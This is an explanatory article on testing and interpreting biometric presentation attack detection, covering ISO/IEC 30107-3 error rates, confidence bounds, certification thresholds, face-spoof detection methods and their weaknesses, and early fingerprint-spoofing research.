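Unlike dust, someone attacking a biometric sensor can adapt to the detection software by changing materials, practising and repeating whatever works. This makes resistance to attack hard to measure and test results easy to misread.

### What the terms mean

The attack instrument in a presentation attack may be an artefact, such as a printed photo, a mask or an artificial finger, or an altered part of the attacker's own body. Instruments made in the same way form a species. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric presentation attack detection* (2023), the international standard usually known as ISO/IEC 30107-3, gives the example of fake fingerprints made from the same material by the same method but with different ridge patterns. A bona fide presentation is normal use in good faith, including clumsy use by someone with little practice.

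An attacker may be an impostor, who wants the system to recognise them as someone else, or a concealer, who wants to avoid recognition, for example because they are on a watch list. Success against one kind of attacker is weak evidence of success against the other, so a test report has to state which kind the testers imitated.

Presentation attack detection (PAD) determines whether a sample comes from a live person using the sensor normally, while matching determines whose sample it is. If an attacker holds up a sharp photo of the account holder, a match is the correct result, so only PAD can stop the attack. If the attacker shows their own bare face, PAD should let it through and the matcher should reject it.

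Testers measure a matcher's false accept rate with ordinary strangers. *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025) therefore warns that the rate gives no information about deliberate attacks. The document sets out the certification rules of the FIDO Alliance, an industry group for passwordless login.

### Three error rates

For each species of attack instrument,

APCER = attacks that PAD classifies as bona fide / all attack presentations,

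IAPAR = impostor attacks that the complete system accepts / all impostor attack presentations.

For genuine users,

BPCER = bona fide presentations that PAD classifies as attacks / all bona fide presentations.

APCER stands for attack presentation classification error rate, IAPAR for impostor attack presentation accept rate, and BPCER for bona fide presentation classification error rate. IAPAR appears in older documents as impostor attack presentation match rate, or IAPMR.

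The attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) measures presentation attack detection (PAD) alone, while the impostor attack presentation accept rate (IAPAR) also covers quality checks and matching. If PAD misses a blurred photo but the matcher rejects it, the attack counts as an error in APCER but not in IAPAR, so an APCER of 5% is not equivalent to an IAPAR of 5%.

FIDO does not count a sensor's failure to respond during an attack as an error, because some systems handle attacks this way. If a genuine user gets no response on every attempt, that counts as a false rejection.

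A vendor can achieve an IAPAR of zero by making the matcher extremely strict. nlfnorm.cz's *ČSN ISO/IEC 30107-3* (2024), the Czech edition of the standard, illustrates this with three configurations:

| Attacks accepted (IAPAR) | Genuine users rejected (FRR) | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 65% | 65% |
| 41% | 1% | 42% |
| 3% | 4% | 7% |

The standard requires testers of complete systems to report this sum, but buyers also need to know the two rates behind it. A sum of 7% could mean that the system accepts 7% of attacks and rejects no genuine users, or that it accepts no attacks and rejects 7% of genuine users.

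Another way to compare systems is to fix one error rate and report the other. BPCER20, for example, is the BPCER at the threshold where APCER is 5%, or 1 in 20. In its 2023 evaluation of face PAD, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) reported each error rate with the other held at 1%, according to Biometric Update's *Biometric presentation attack detection shows maturity in NIST evaluation*.

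### Why an average over species misleads

ISO/IEC 30107-3 compares two systems in a test with ten species, each presented 100 times. The first system detects every attack from nine species and none from the tenth, so it stops 90% overall. The second stops 85% of attacks from every species. The first has the better average, but an attacker who discovers the tenth species will get past it every time, compared with 15% of the time for the second.

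The ranking reverses if the operator can keep the tenth species out. For example, if it is a full-head mask, a guard standing next to the gate would notice it, and the first system would stop everything else.

Testers must therefore report APCER separately for each species. For security decisions, the standard recommends using the highest APCER among species within a given attack potential, a measure of the attacker's knowledge, skill, resources and motivation. This figure overstates the risk from attackers who choose an instrument at random or because it is easy to make, but understates the risk from someone who finds a more effective, untested instrument.

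Averaging APCER and BPCER into a single score does not conform to the standard either. A system that misses 10% of attacks and rejects no genuine users would get the same score as one that misses no attacks and rejects 10% of genuine users.

Even the error rate for one species of attack instrument depends on who made the instruments. The age, thickness and moisture of an artificial fingerprint can affect the result, and a more experienced tester may succeed more often. ISO/IEC warns that another laboratory may not reproduce the error rates.

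### How the errors combine

Suppose a matcher accepts 90% of good photos of the account holder and PAD misses 5% of them. If the two errors are independent, the share of photos that get in is

0.90 × 0.05 = 4.5%.

The errors may well be related, because a sharp, well-lit photo is more likely to pass both checks than a blurred one. If every photo that PAD misses also matches, the rate rises to 5%, which is the maximum because each successful photo has to get past PAD. Since the matcher accepts photos so often, improving PAD is the main way to reduce the risk.

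An attacker can also try more than once. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

| Accepted per attempt | 5 attempts | 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5% | 21% | 37% |
| 7% | 30% | 52% |

Repeated attempts with the same photo are not fully independent. Some photos will fail every time and others will work almost every time, so the true figure is probably lower than the one in the table. But an attacker who varies the lighting, angle or instrument will come closer to the table's figure, so limiting the number of attempts matters as much as keeping the error rate low.

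### False alarms when attacks are rare

PAD also stops genuine users, and when attacks are rare, nearly all its alarms are false. Take 10,000 presentations that include one attack. With a BPCER of 3%, PAD stops

9,999 × 0.03 ≈ 300

genuine users. Even if it also detects the attack, only one alarm in 301 is real.

When attacks are common, a much larger share of the same PAD software's alarms are real. If 100 of the 10,000 presentations are attacks, APCER is 5% and BPCER is 3%, PAD raises 95 correct alarms and 297 false ones, so about one alarm in four is real. A vendor's test, in which attacks may outnumber genuine attempts, can make the software look even better.

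An alarm is therefore a reason to ask for another attempt or another form of identification, and is seldom enough to accuse someone of fraud. A second attempt would reduce the share of rejected genuine users from 3% to 0.09% if errors were independent, but in practice the same people tend to fail again. According to the standard, these errors may be most frequent among people whose use of the sensor only just meets the vendor's instructions, such as those with dirty fingers. A test that excludes such people will underestimate the BPCER in everyday use.

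### What a perfect score shows

In March 2026, the laboratory BixeLab reported a test of Oz Forensics' face PAD software on phones running Android 16 and iOS 26. According to Biometric Update's *Oz Forensics passes Level 3 biometric PAD evaluation by BixeLab*, the test consisted of 100 attacks and 50 genuine transactions with ten subjects. The attacks used four species of instruments that imitated five consenting people. The software made no errors, so APCER and BPCER were both 0%.

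Zero errors in a limited number of trials do not mean that the true error rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of no errors in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting this chance to 5% gives the 95% upper bound

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Part of the test | Error-free trials | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| All attacks | 100 | 3.0% |
| Genuine transactions | 50 | 5.8% |
| One species, if evenly split | 25 | 11.3% |

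The last row matters most for security because APCER is calculated separately for each species. A laboratory needs 42 error-free trials per species to show with 95% confidence that APCER is below 7%, and 299 to show that it is below 1%.

These bounds assume that trials are independent, but repeated attempts with the same few people are not. Suppose BixeLab made one instrument per person and species, 20 in all, and presented each five times. If an instrument that fails once always fails, the test has only 20 independent results, five per species. The upper bound then rises to 14% for all attacks combined and 45% for a single species. If each of the ten subjects would always pass or always fail, the bound for genuine users is 26%. The true uncertainty lies between these figures and those in the table.

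The result is still useful because it makes a gross weakness unlikely. If the software missed half of all attacks from one species, the chance of 25 independent error-free trials would be about 1 in 34 million, but with only five independent results it would be 1 in 32.

Measuring a low BPCER accurately takes far more people. The standard recommends more genuine presentations than the "rule of 30" requires. Under this rule, testers need to observe at least 30 errors to be 90% confident that the true rate is within 30% of the measured rate. For a BPCER of 3%, observing 30 errors takes about 1,000 presentations, twenty times as many as in the Oz Forensics test.

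Running more trials does not show how a system handles attacks the laboratory did not try. According to nlfnorm.cz, the result "does not provide any information" about them. BixeLab's guidance, described in Biometric Update's *Level 3 biometric PAD tests are spiking, BixeLab offers guidance on interpretation*, similarly ties each result to the instruments, procedure and implementation in the test. A software update or a different camera can make an earlier result obsolete.

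### A standard without a pass mark

ISO/IEC 30107-3 defines how to test presentation attack detection (PAD) and report the results, but it sets no maximum error rate. A laboratory could find that a product misses half of the test attacks and still produce a report that conforms to the standard. If a vendor advertises "ISO 30107-3 compliance", the buyer needs to ask which attacks the laboratory tried and how many succeeded.

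The standard uses "levels" only for the part of the system under test: PAD alone, the capture equipment or the complete system. Levels 1, 2 and 3, which describe the difficulty of the attacks, come from laboratories. The rules for Level 1 in iBeta's *ISO PAD and FIDO Testing Comparison 2022* (2022), from a US testing laboratory, show how specific these choices are:

| | PAD only | Complete system |
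|---|---|---|
| Subjects | 10 | 6 |
| Species | 6 | 6 |
| Maximum material cost per species | $30 | $30 |
| Presentations | 900 | 360 |
| Successful attacks allowed | 0% | 0% |

Typical Level 1 instruments are photos, paper masks and short videos on a phone or laptop screen. If the 900 presentations are all attacks and evenly split, each species gets 150, and a perfect score gives an upper bound of 2.0% on the attack success rate for each species, under the independence assumption. That is much lower than the 11.3% for one species in Oz Forensics' Level 3 test. Higher levels use more difficult attacks but may provide weaker statistical evidence, so a buyer should look at the results for every level the product has passed.

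Security evaluations under the Common Criteria, an international framework for certifying IT products, are stricter. Evaluators first measure the error rates, then search for an attack that works repeatedly within the agreed attack potential. If they find one, the product fails, even if its average error rates are low. ISO/IEC's *Information security — Criteria and methodology for security evaluation of biometric systems* (2020) includes pass criteria, minimum test sizes and maximum error rates for these evaluations.

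### Current acceptance thresholds

NIST, the FIDO Alliance and Android each set their own limits on accepted attacks. The Android figures below date from July 2024.

| Scheme | Maximum rate of accepted attacks | Applies to |
|---|---|---|
| NIST SP 800-63B-4 | below 7% (recommended) | Each species |
| FIDO component certification, levels 1 and 1+ | 15% | Each species |
| FIDO component certification, levels 2 and 2+ | 7% | Each species |
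| FIDO face verification for remote identity checks | 7% | Each species |
| | below 4% | All attacks together |
| Android Class 3 | 7% | All species together |
| Android Class 2 | 20% | All species together |
| Android Class 1 | 30% | All species together |

The NIST figure comes from *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues, 2025), which covers logins to US government services. The guidelines require PAD for face recognition, recommend it for fingerprints and irises, and prohibit voice comparison. An earlier draft only recommended PAD and set the limit at 15%, as the liveness vendor FaceTec noted in its comments. FaceTec wanted a limit of zero, but no finite test could prove that a product meets it.

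The NIST guidelines allow ten consecutive failed attempts with PAD that meets the requirements, or five without PAD, before each further attempt must be delayed by at least 30 seconds. If each attempt had an independent 7% chance of being accepted, at least one of ten would succeed about half the time. However, NIST allows biometrics only in combination with a physical authenticator, such as the user's phone, so the attacker would also have to obtain that.

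FIDO tests six attack species that are easy to make (Level A) and eight harder ones (Level B), with 15 subjects. It compares the upper end of an 80% confidence interval with the limit for false rejections, but uses the measured rate for accepted attacks. A product that accepts 10 of 150 attacks from one species has a rate of 6.7% and meets the 7% limit, although the 95% upper bound on that rate is about 11%. FIDO expects vendors to aim well below the limits to avoid failing by chance.

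The two limits for remote identity checks complement each other. A system that accepted 7% of attacks from every species would meet the first limit but not the overall one. A system could meet the overall limit while accepting 55% of attacks from one of the 14 species if it stopped every attack from the other 13, assuming equal numbers of attacks from each species.

Android's overall figures have this weakness. Android's *Measure biometric unlock security* bases the classes on the spoof acceptance rate, the false acceptance rate and how well the system protects biometric data if an attacker compromises the phone's software. Android sets separate limits for single species, but they are loose. In Class 2, a phone may accept up to 40% of attacks from one species, although Android strongly recommends no more than 20%. Establishing a phone's rate requires independent third-party tests, according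 to Biometric Update's *Biometric authentication vs AI threats*.

Critics have called even the top class too lenient. Biometric Update's *Biometrics pros school Google on Android PAD specs* reports the view that "strong" protection should mean an error rate closer to 1%. Such a limit would also require larger tests, because 150 attacks per species are too few to show with 95% confidence that a phone meets it for every species, even if every attack failed.

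The schemes that use a 7% limit are not interchangeable, because the limit may apply to one attack species or to all of them together, laboratories may choose different attack instruments, and one FIDO transaction can include several attempts. FIDO also changed its limit to 7% in 2020 and added the 15% level in 2021.

### Reading a test report

- Which version, device and threshold did the laboratory test, and are they the ones you will use?
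- Did it test PAD alone or the complete system, and against impostors or concealers?
- Which species did it use, and how much skill, time and money did they take to make?
- How many attacks from each species succeeded, and out of how many?
- How many different instruments and imitated people were there?
- What is the 95% upper bound for the worst species?
- How many genuine users did the system reject at the same threshold, and do the test subjects resemble your users?
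- How many attempts made up one transaction, and how did the laboratory count cases where the sensor did not respond?
- Who set the pass mark, and does it apply to each species or to the average?
- Is there a separate test for injection attacks, which ISO/IEC 30107-3 does not cover?

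## Detecting photos, screens and masks in face recognition

A photo or mask copies how a face looks but not all of its physical properties. Presentation attack detection (PAD) checks for a property the copy lacks, so each method works against some attack instruments and fails against others.

### What each instrument fails to reproduce

A printed photo is flat and still, has no pulse, and shows the texture of paper and ink. Attackers can hide some of these signs by bending the paper or cutting out the eyes so their own blinking shows through. A screen is also flat, but it can play a video of a face that moves and blinks. It emits light instead of reflecting it, and its pixels can leave a pattern in the camera image.

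Unlike photos and screens, masks have the depth of a face. *Face Presentation Attack Detection* (Marcel, 2025) describes rigid resin masks that attackers print from a 3D model of the victim's face. These have the right shape but cannot smile or frown. A silicone mask moves with the wearer's face, and a custom one costs about $4,000. A generic silicone mask can hide the wearer's identity but can't make them look like a particular person. Resin and silicone masks both reflect infrared light differently from skin.

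Makeup is the hardest to detect by physical means, because the attacker's own skin, warmth, pulse and movement are still there. The remaining signs appear only in parts of the face, such as the edge of a false nose or an unusual skin texture.

A photo is enough to fool a face recognition system that has no effective check against spoofing. Marcel lists the Galaxy Nexus, a 2011 phone that unlocked when shown a photo of its owner, and parcel lockers in China that primary school children opened with a photo in 2019.

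### Detection methods and their blind spots

| Method | Hardware | Best against | Often misses | Genuine users at risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texture and screen patterns | Ordinary camera | Prints, screens | Masks, sharp displays | People with poor cameras |
| Depth | Two cameras, or a dot projector and camera | Prints, screens | Masks, makeup | People in strong sunlight |
| Near infrared | Infrared lamp and camera | Screens, many prints | Some masks, makeup | People whose glasses cause glare |
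| Shortwave infrared | Specialised sensor | Prints, masks | Makeup, small coverings | People with bandages or thick cosmetics |
| Heat | Thermal camera | Prints, screens, thick masks | Warm thin masks, makeup | People coming in from the cold |
| Pulse | Ordinary camera, several seconds | Prints, full masks | Good video replays, makeup | People with dark skin, people who move |
| Prompted movement | Ordinary camera | Prints, fixed recordings | Silicone masks, makeup, animated faces | People with limited movement, sight or hearing |
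| Coloured light | Bright screen and camera | Recorded videos | Masks, makeup | People outdoors |
| Trained classifier | Ordinary camera | Attacks like those in training | New instruments and settings | People or cameras unlike those in training |

### What an ordinary camera can record

A camera pointed at a screen samples one grid of pixels with another. If the screen's pixels are s camera pixels apart in the image, with s close to 1, the two grids produce stripes (a moiré pattern) with a spacing of about

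s / |s − 1|

camera pixels. At s = 1.05 the stripes are 21 pixels apart and easy to detect. They fade when the screen is slightly out of focus or its pixels are too fine for the lens.

Preprocessing can also remove such evidence. Many detectors shrink the face to 224 by 224 pixels. If the face is 15 cm wide, each pixel then covers 0.67 mm, which is too coarse to show the ink dots of a magazine-quality print, spaced about 0.17 mm apart. A texture check should therefore examine the face at its original resolution.

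Pulse detection measures the slight change in skin colour with each heartbeat. A recording of T seconds can separate frequencies 1/T hertz apart, so ten seconds give a resolution of 6 beats per minute. A phone that has to unlock within a second records only one or two beats. Melanin absorbs part of the light that carries the signal, which makes the pulse harder to measure in people with dark skin. A high-quality video of the victim can also contain their pulse.

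Prompts to move make a fixed recording less useful. If the software asks for three movements in a row, each chosen at random from four, a recording of one sequence matches 1 time in 64. The prompts give no protection against a person in a silicone mask or an animated face that someone controls live.

A phone can also flash random colours on its screen and check that the face reflects them at the right moments. Paper reflects the colours too, so the software must examine how the light falls across the nose and cheeks. The method depends on the surroundings. For a screen of area A and brightness L at distance d, the light reaching the face is roughly

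E = L × A / d².

A 100 cm² screen with a brightness of 500 candelas per square metre, held 30 cm away, adds about 56 lux. That is 14% of the light in a 400-lux office but only 0.6% of the light in outdoor shade at 10,000 lux.

Trained classifiers learn from labelled images which combinations of signs separate real faces from attacks. They need no extra hardware, and developers can improve them by using data from other sensors only during training. *CPG-PAD* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier networks that learned to estimate depth and pulse from ordinary images, which directs them towards physical differences instead of incidental textures.

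Combining such a detector with the face recogniser can greatly reduce the share of attacks accepted. In an older experiment that Marcel presents, four recognisers on their own accepted between 88.5% and 95% of presentation attacks. After the researchers combined the recognisers' scores with PAD scores, the combined systems accepted between 2.6% and 5.7%.

### What extra sensors add

Two cameras measure depth from the shift of each point between their images. If the cameras are a distance B apart and have a focal length of f pixels, an error of one pixel in this shift changes the estimated distance Z by about

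Z² / (f × B).

With f = 1,000 and B = 5 cm, the error is 3 mm for a face 40 cm away, which is small enough to measure a nose. At 2 m the error is 8 cm, which is too large unless the software measures shifts to a fraction of a pixel or the cameras are farther apart. Structured light replaces one camera with a projector that casts a pattern of infrared dots, so it also works in the dark. The software should look for the shape of a nose and eye sockets, because a bent photo also has depth.

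Phone and tablet screens emit almost no infrared light, so a face replayed on one looks dark to a near-infrared camera. According to Marcel, most coloured inks should also be barely visible in this range, and wavelengths of 850 to 950 nm help distinguish skin from other materials. However, some black toners absorb infrared, so a printed face may still be visible.

Water in the skin absorbs much of the light around 1,450 nm, in the shortwave infrared, so skin contrasts more strongly with silicone, resin and paper. Marcel reports that even low-resolution sensors for this range greatly improve detection. A thermal camera can detect simple photos and masks from the average temperature of parts of the face, but detecting makeup requires a much more detailed temperature map.

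### Testing on a dataset the detector has never seen

A classifier can score well by learning accidental features of its training data. If all the attacks in a dataset come from one printer and all the real faces from one room, the classifier may learn to recognise the printer or the room. Researchers therefore use a leave-one-dataset-out test. They train on three of four public datasets and test on the fourth, then repeat until each dataset has been the test set.

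The four datasets usually used to test detection are MSU-MFSD, CASIA-FASD, Replay-Attack and OULU-NPU. They were published between 2012 and 2017 and contain print and screen-replay attacks, but no 3D masks. Papers usually report the half total error rate, which is the average of APCER (the share of attacks accepted) and BPCER (the share of genuine presentations rejected).

*Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Domain-Generalizable Face Anti-Spoofing* (Feng, Gallin-Martel and colleagues, 2026) compares 15 existing vision models trained on large image collections. It selects DINOv2 with Registers, which learned from images without human labels, and trains it further on faces and simulated attacks. *DINOFAS* (Ibrahim, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) adapts the newer DINOv3. Its detector learns a reference point for real faces and treats distance from it as a sign of an attack, because real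 faces vary less than attacks do. *Context-Predictive Low-Rank Adaptation for Face Presentation Attack Detection* (Yusuf, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) adapts CLIP, a model trained on pairs of images and captions, by also training it to predict the features of hidden parts of the face.

| Unseen dataset | Feng and colleagues | DINOFAS | Yusuf and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSU-MFSD | 8.9% | 3.8% | 2.5% |
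| CASIA-FASD | 4.5% | 7.6% | 3.3% |
| Replay-Attack | 9.8% | 17.3% | 5.3% |
| OULU-NPU | 7.4% | 7.8% | 3.9% |
| Average | 7.6% | 9.1% | 3.7% |

DINOFAS's error ranges from 3.8% to 17.3% depending on the unseen dataset, so its average is a poor forecast for any particular site. Larger models are not always better, and a bigger version of DINOFAS had an average error of 11.4%. Feng and colleagues list a system that adds a large language model and reaches 1.3%, but it has 3.1 billion parameters, compared with 87 million for theirs.

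Two of these studies also used information that an operator at a new site would lack. Feng and colleagues set the decision threshold on the test data, at the point where the two error rates are equal. Yusuf and colleagues chose which version of their model to test using labelled examples from the supposedly unseen dataset. To do the same, an operator would have to collect and label attacks on site before switching the system on.

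Training on more varied data reduces errors. Yusuf and colleagues' detector had an average error of 11.4% after training on one dataset, 3.7% after training on three, and 2.4% after they added another dataset, CelebA-Spoof. When they trained it on three of the usual datasets and tested it on CelebA-Spoof, it accepted 11.3% of attacks and rejected 10.2% of genuine presentations.

In *Foundation Models for Face Presentation Attack Detection*, Lorenz, George and Marcel (2026) measured how much pretrained models already capture about attacks. They used linear probing, which left the 24 models unchanged and trained only a final layer to turn each model's output into a score. They trained this layer on one of four datasets and tested it on all four. InternViT-6B did best on the dataset used for training, with an average error of 1.6%, but its average error on the other datasets was 32.0%, compared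 with 50% for random guessing.

Specialised detectors did no better. The error rate of DeepPixBiS, a compact network that Lorenz and colleagues trained in full for this task, rose from 3.4% on familiar data to 43.1% on unfamiliar data. After training on Replay-Attack, it made no errors on that dataset's test images but erred in 47% to 61% of cases on the other datasets. A vendor's near-perfect score on familiar data is therefore almost no evidence of how well a detector will perform on other data. Lorenz and colleagues also tested a general vision-language model not trained for the task, and its error averaged 35% across the four datasets.

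### Attack types missing from the training data

Another test leaves one kind of attack out of the training data, then measures the detector's errors on that kind. The SiW-Mv2 dataset can be used for this test with 14 kinds of attack, including photos, masks and makeup. The table shows the average of the two error rates for some of them when each was left out of training.

| Unseen attack | DINOFAS | Yusuf and colleagues |
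|---|---|---|
| Silicone mask | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| Print | 9.9% | 0.2% |
| Screen replay | 5.9% | 9.2% |
| Makeup to hide identity | 7.5% | 12.5% |
| "Funny eye" covering | 19.6% | 11.6% |
| Average of all 14 | 4.3% | 3.4% |

Both detectors performed better on silicone masks than on video replays, even though the masks cost far more. A likely reason is that the training data still contained other masks but no other attack that resembled a screen. An attack's novelty to the detector may matter more than its cost.

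A low average error can also hide a serious weakness. In *Generalized Disguise Makeup Presentation Attack Detection Using an Attention-Guided Patch-Based Framework*, Taraghi, Aghaei and Moghaddam (2026) tested their detector on SiW-Mv2 with all attack types in the training data. Its average error for silicone masks was 2.7%. With false rejections limited to 1% of genuine presentations, it detected 25% of the silicone masks and 43% of the transparent ones. These percentages are uncertain because they could come from as few as four silicone and seven transparent mask samples, but a buyer who needs few false rejections should ask for the detection rate at that limit instead of the average error.

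The study focused mainly on disguise makeup, which combines cosmetics with latex or silicone pieces. For it, researchers collected 853 images of 635 disguised people and 719 images of undisguised people. Because a disguise may change only the nose or the cheeks, the detector examines seven regions of the face separately and gives more weight to those that seem most informative. It accepted 6.8% of disguises and rejected 11.1% of genuine faces. Blurred or poorly lit images caused many of the errors.

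Performance in real use could be worse. The disguises came from websites and makeup artists' Instagram pages, while many of the undisguised faces came from general photo collections, so a detector could partly learn to tell professional portfolio pictures from other photos. A fairer test would use photos of the same people with and without the disguise, taken with the same camera.

### A moving camera and four masks

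Border officers might one day check faces through a camera in their glasses. *Decoupled Representation Learning for Face Presentation Attack Detection under Smart Glass Capture* (Ramachandra, Vetrekar and colleagues, 2026) describes recordings of 50 people, and of 15 people wearing silicone masks, made with Ray-Ban Meta glasses. In some recordings the subject sat in a car, 1 to 2 m from the camera, and in others the subject walked towards it from about 6 m away, indoors or outdoors.

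The detector's threshold was set to accept 1% of masks in validation data, then applied to new people and a new mask.

| Trained on | Tested on | Masks accepted | Genuine presentations rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | Car | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Moving | Moving | 5.2% | 24.7% |
| Moving | Car | 0.04% | 38.4% |
| Car | Moving | 20.5% | 2.0% |

The detectors failed in different ways when the setting changed. The one trained on people walking rejected more than a third of genuine presentations in cars, which an operator would notice within hours. The one trained on people in cars accepted a fifth of the masks when people were walking, which an operator might not notice until after an incident. An operator who moves a camera should therefore repeat the attack test, even if genuine users are still getting through.

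The numbers are very uncertain because the dataset contains 297,000 images but only four different masks, two for training, one for validation and one for testing. Ramachandra and colleagues repeated the experiment three times with different splits. The 95% confidence interval for the average error in the moving setting runs from 1.7% to 55.7%, and thousands more pictures of the same masks would narrow it very little.

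### Independent evaluations

*Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10* (Ngan, Grother and Hom, 2023) reports NIST's first evaluation of face presentation attack detection (PAD). NIST ran 82 algorithms on about 20,000 attacks and 21,000 genuine presentations. The attacks fell into nine categories, some of which NIST kept secret so that developers could not tune their software to the test. NIST tested all 82 algorithms on detecting impersonation, and 27 of them also on detecting people hiding their identity.

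The algorithms were passive, meaning they analysed ordinary images, mostly stills, without asking the user to do anything. Most had difficulty detecting realistic silicone masks. According to Biometric Update's *Alice gets high scores for PAD, face biometric ID verification*, only three algorithms rejected fewer than 5% of genuine users in that part of the test. Combining several algorithms improved detection, though their false alarms can also add up. These results are now three years old and describe software that vendors have since replaced.

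The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) tests complete products with volunteers at a facility in Maryland. In its first demonstration, a system had to reject no more than 3% of genuine presentations. Biometric Update's *ID R&D reveals top passive biometric PAD scores in DHS evaluation* reports that one passive system met this limit on both Android phones in the test and detected every attack. Biometric Update's *Idemia liveness detection tops DHS evaluation* reports that the demonstration showed passive and active systems can be effective but needed to produce fewer false rejections.

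The department's 2025 Remote Identity Validation Rally tested six active and 12 passive systems. Real users went through the whole capture process with the active systems, and testers also measured how long it took and how satisfied the users were. Passive systems analysed samples the testers had already recorded. A passive system's result may therefore leave out people who gave up or could not take a usable picture, which makes the two groups hard to compare.

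The results varied widely. An active system from Identy.io accepted no attacks, the best security result of all 18, according to Biometric Update's *Identy biometric PAD, Incode and Microblink document validation among RIVR winners*. Paravision (2026) says its product was the only passive one to meet every threshold, which would mean the other 11 passive systems each missed at least one. IDEMIA Public Security (2026) says its system also met them all. If both statements are correct, IDEMIA's system was active.

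Vendors can stay anonymous in these tests, and those with good results have more reason to identify themselves. They may also publish only part of a result. Biometric Update's *Aware active and passive liveness tested in RIVR's biometric PAD track* reports Aware's claim that its active system blocked all attacks in classes A and B and its passive system blocked all attacks in class C. The claim doesn't cover all three classes for either system, so a buyer should ask for the missing figures. Buyers should also check which test an alias comes from, because "P9" was ID R&D in the first demonstration and Paravision in the 2025 rally.

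Consumer groups have run simpler tests on phones. In 2019 the Dutch Consumentenbond unlocked 42 of 110 phones (38%) with a photo of the owner. In 2023 the British group Which? unlocked 19 of 48 new models (40%) with photos of the owner printed on an office printer. The groups tested different models, so the figures do not establish a trend, but they show that a photo, the cheapest instrument, could still unlock many phones on sale long after the Galaxy Nexus.

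### Age checks

An age check estimates how old a face looks and usually does not compare it with a stored one. Without that comparison, an attacker can use a picture of any adult, and presentation attack detection (PAD) is the only safeguard.

In July 2025 the chat service Discord introduced face checks for users in the United Kingdom to comply with new rules on adult content. PC Gamer and The Verge reported that people passed by pointing the camera at a screen showing the main character of the video game *Death Stranding*. The instruction to open the mouth did not stop them, because the game's photo mode lets players change the character's expression. A check for screen patterns or reflected coloured light would have tested whether the face was on a screen.

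### Differences between demographic groups

Presentation attack detection (PAD) can be unfair if it stops attacks on some groups less often or rejects genuine users from some groups more often. Idemia says its system caught every attack in each gender, race and skin-tone group in the first DHS demonstration, but that result doesn't cover false rejections.

The closest large study measured the whole remote identification process. In *A Large-scale Study of Performance and Equity of Commercial Remote Identity Verification Technologies Across Demographics* (2024), Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues tested five commercial services with 3,991 people. For two services, results were equal across demographic groups within the margin of error. Another rejected Black participants and people with darker skin more often. These services also compare the selfie with an identity document, so their rejection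 rates are not BPCERs, and the difference may come from matching, image quality or PAD.

Measuring a difference in BPCER itself requires many people. A tester needs about 750 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates of 6% and 3%, at the usual 5% significance level. Ramachandra and colleagues tested with ten genuine people at a time, all aged 18 to 40, so a result like theirs cannot rule out even a large gap between groups. Operators who record rejections by group, with users' consent, can collect better evidence than most laboratories if they check which rejected people were genuine.

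### Choosing a sensor and method

A phone has to unlock quickly, even in the dark, for one regular user. Structured light or stereo depth with near infrared suits it best, because both work without any action from the user and stop the photos and screens a thief is most likely to try. They do not stop every mask, and Marcel notes that a specially made one fooled the iPhone X, which measures depth, in 2017. A phone with only an ordinary front camera should require a fingerprint or PIN for payments and other sensitive actions.

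At a staffed gate, the operator controls the lighting, distance and camera, and can spread the cost of better sensors over thousands of travellers. Depth and near-infrared sensors can detect flat fakes such as photos and screens, and a shortwave-infrared sensor adds protection against masks. Staff can also watch for photos and screens, but they are less likely to notice a good silicone mask. Marcel describes a young man who boarded a flight from Hong Kong to Canada in a silicone mask of an old man. The gate should therefore alert staff to suspicious material even when the face looks normal to them, so they can ask for a closer inspection in private. Disguise makeup may still get past these checks.

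An unattended web check has to work with whatever camera the user owns, which usually means colour images alone. A trained classifier combined with randomly timed coloured light is a reasonable choice, with prompted movement as an alternative for people in bright surroundings. The service should limit attempts, test the classifier on cameras and attacks missing from its training data, and send doubtful cases to a person. It also needs a separate defence against deepfake video that software substitutes for the camera feed. An attacker may find a silicone mask worth buying to get into a high-value account, so the service should require further evidence for such accounts, such as a passport chip scan or a branch visit.

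## Detecting artificial fingerprints

A fingerprint sensor records the ridges and valleys of a fingertip, and matching software compares details such as the points where ridges end or fork. An artificial fingerprint has to reproduce this pattern in a material that affects the sensor much as skin does. It usually doesn't have to look like a finger, because most sensors are unattended.

### What the sensors measure

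Many optical sensors shine light at the underside of a glass plate on which the finger rests. As Yu, Niu and colleagues (2023) explain in *A Review of Fingerprint Sensors*, a common design relies on total reflection. Light bounces back if it strikes the surface at more than a critical angle θ, where

sin θ = refractive index above the glass / refractive index of the glass.

For glass with a refractive index of 1.5, the critical angle is 42° under a valley, which contains air, and 69° under a ridge, which has an index of about 1.4. Light that arrives at 50° therefore reflects at the valleys and escapes at the ridges, so the ridges appear dark. An artificial ridge with a similar refractive index produces the same dark line.

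A capacitive sensor contains a grid of tiny metal plates. Each plate forms a capacitor with the skin above it, and its capacitance is

C = ε × A / d,

where A is the area of the plate, d the distance to the skin, and ε depends on the material between them. Ridges are closer than valleys, so they give higher values. This works because skin conducts electricity. A dry, insulating copy usually fails, but one that contains water can pass.

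An ultrasonic sensor sends sound pulses into the finger and records the echoes. Valleys reflect more of the sound because they contain air. Longer scans also capture depth, according to *A Survey on Deep Learning Techniques for Fingerprint Presentation Attack Detection* (Li and Ramachandra, 2026). An artificial ridge that carries sound about as well as skin can produce similar echoes, so this measurement, like the other two, cannot prove by itself that the ridges belong to living tissue.

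### From gummy fingers to a phone

Testers had already fooled fingerprint systems by 1998, but research on the problem largely goes back to a Japanese study of "gummy fingers" made of gelatin. *Importance of Open Discussion on Adversarial Analyses for Mobile Security Technologies* (Matsumoto, 2002) presented tests of 11 devices, seven optical and four capacitive. Five volunteers took part, and the tests counted how many of 100 attempts each device accepted. Every device accepted gelatin fingers, including two with a built-in check for live fingers. *Useless or used less?*, a review of research on sweat pores, reports acceptance rates of 68% to 100%.

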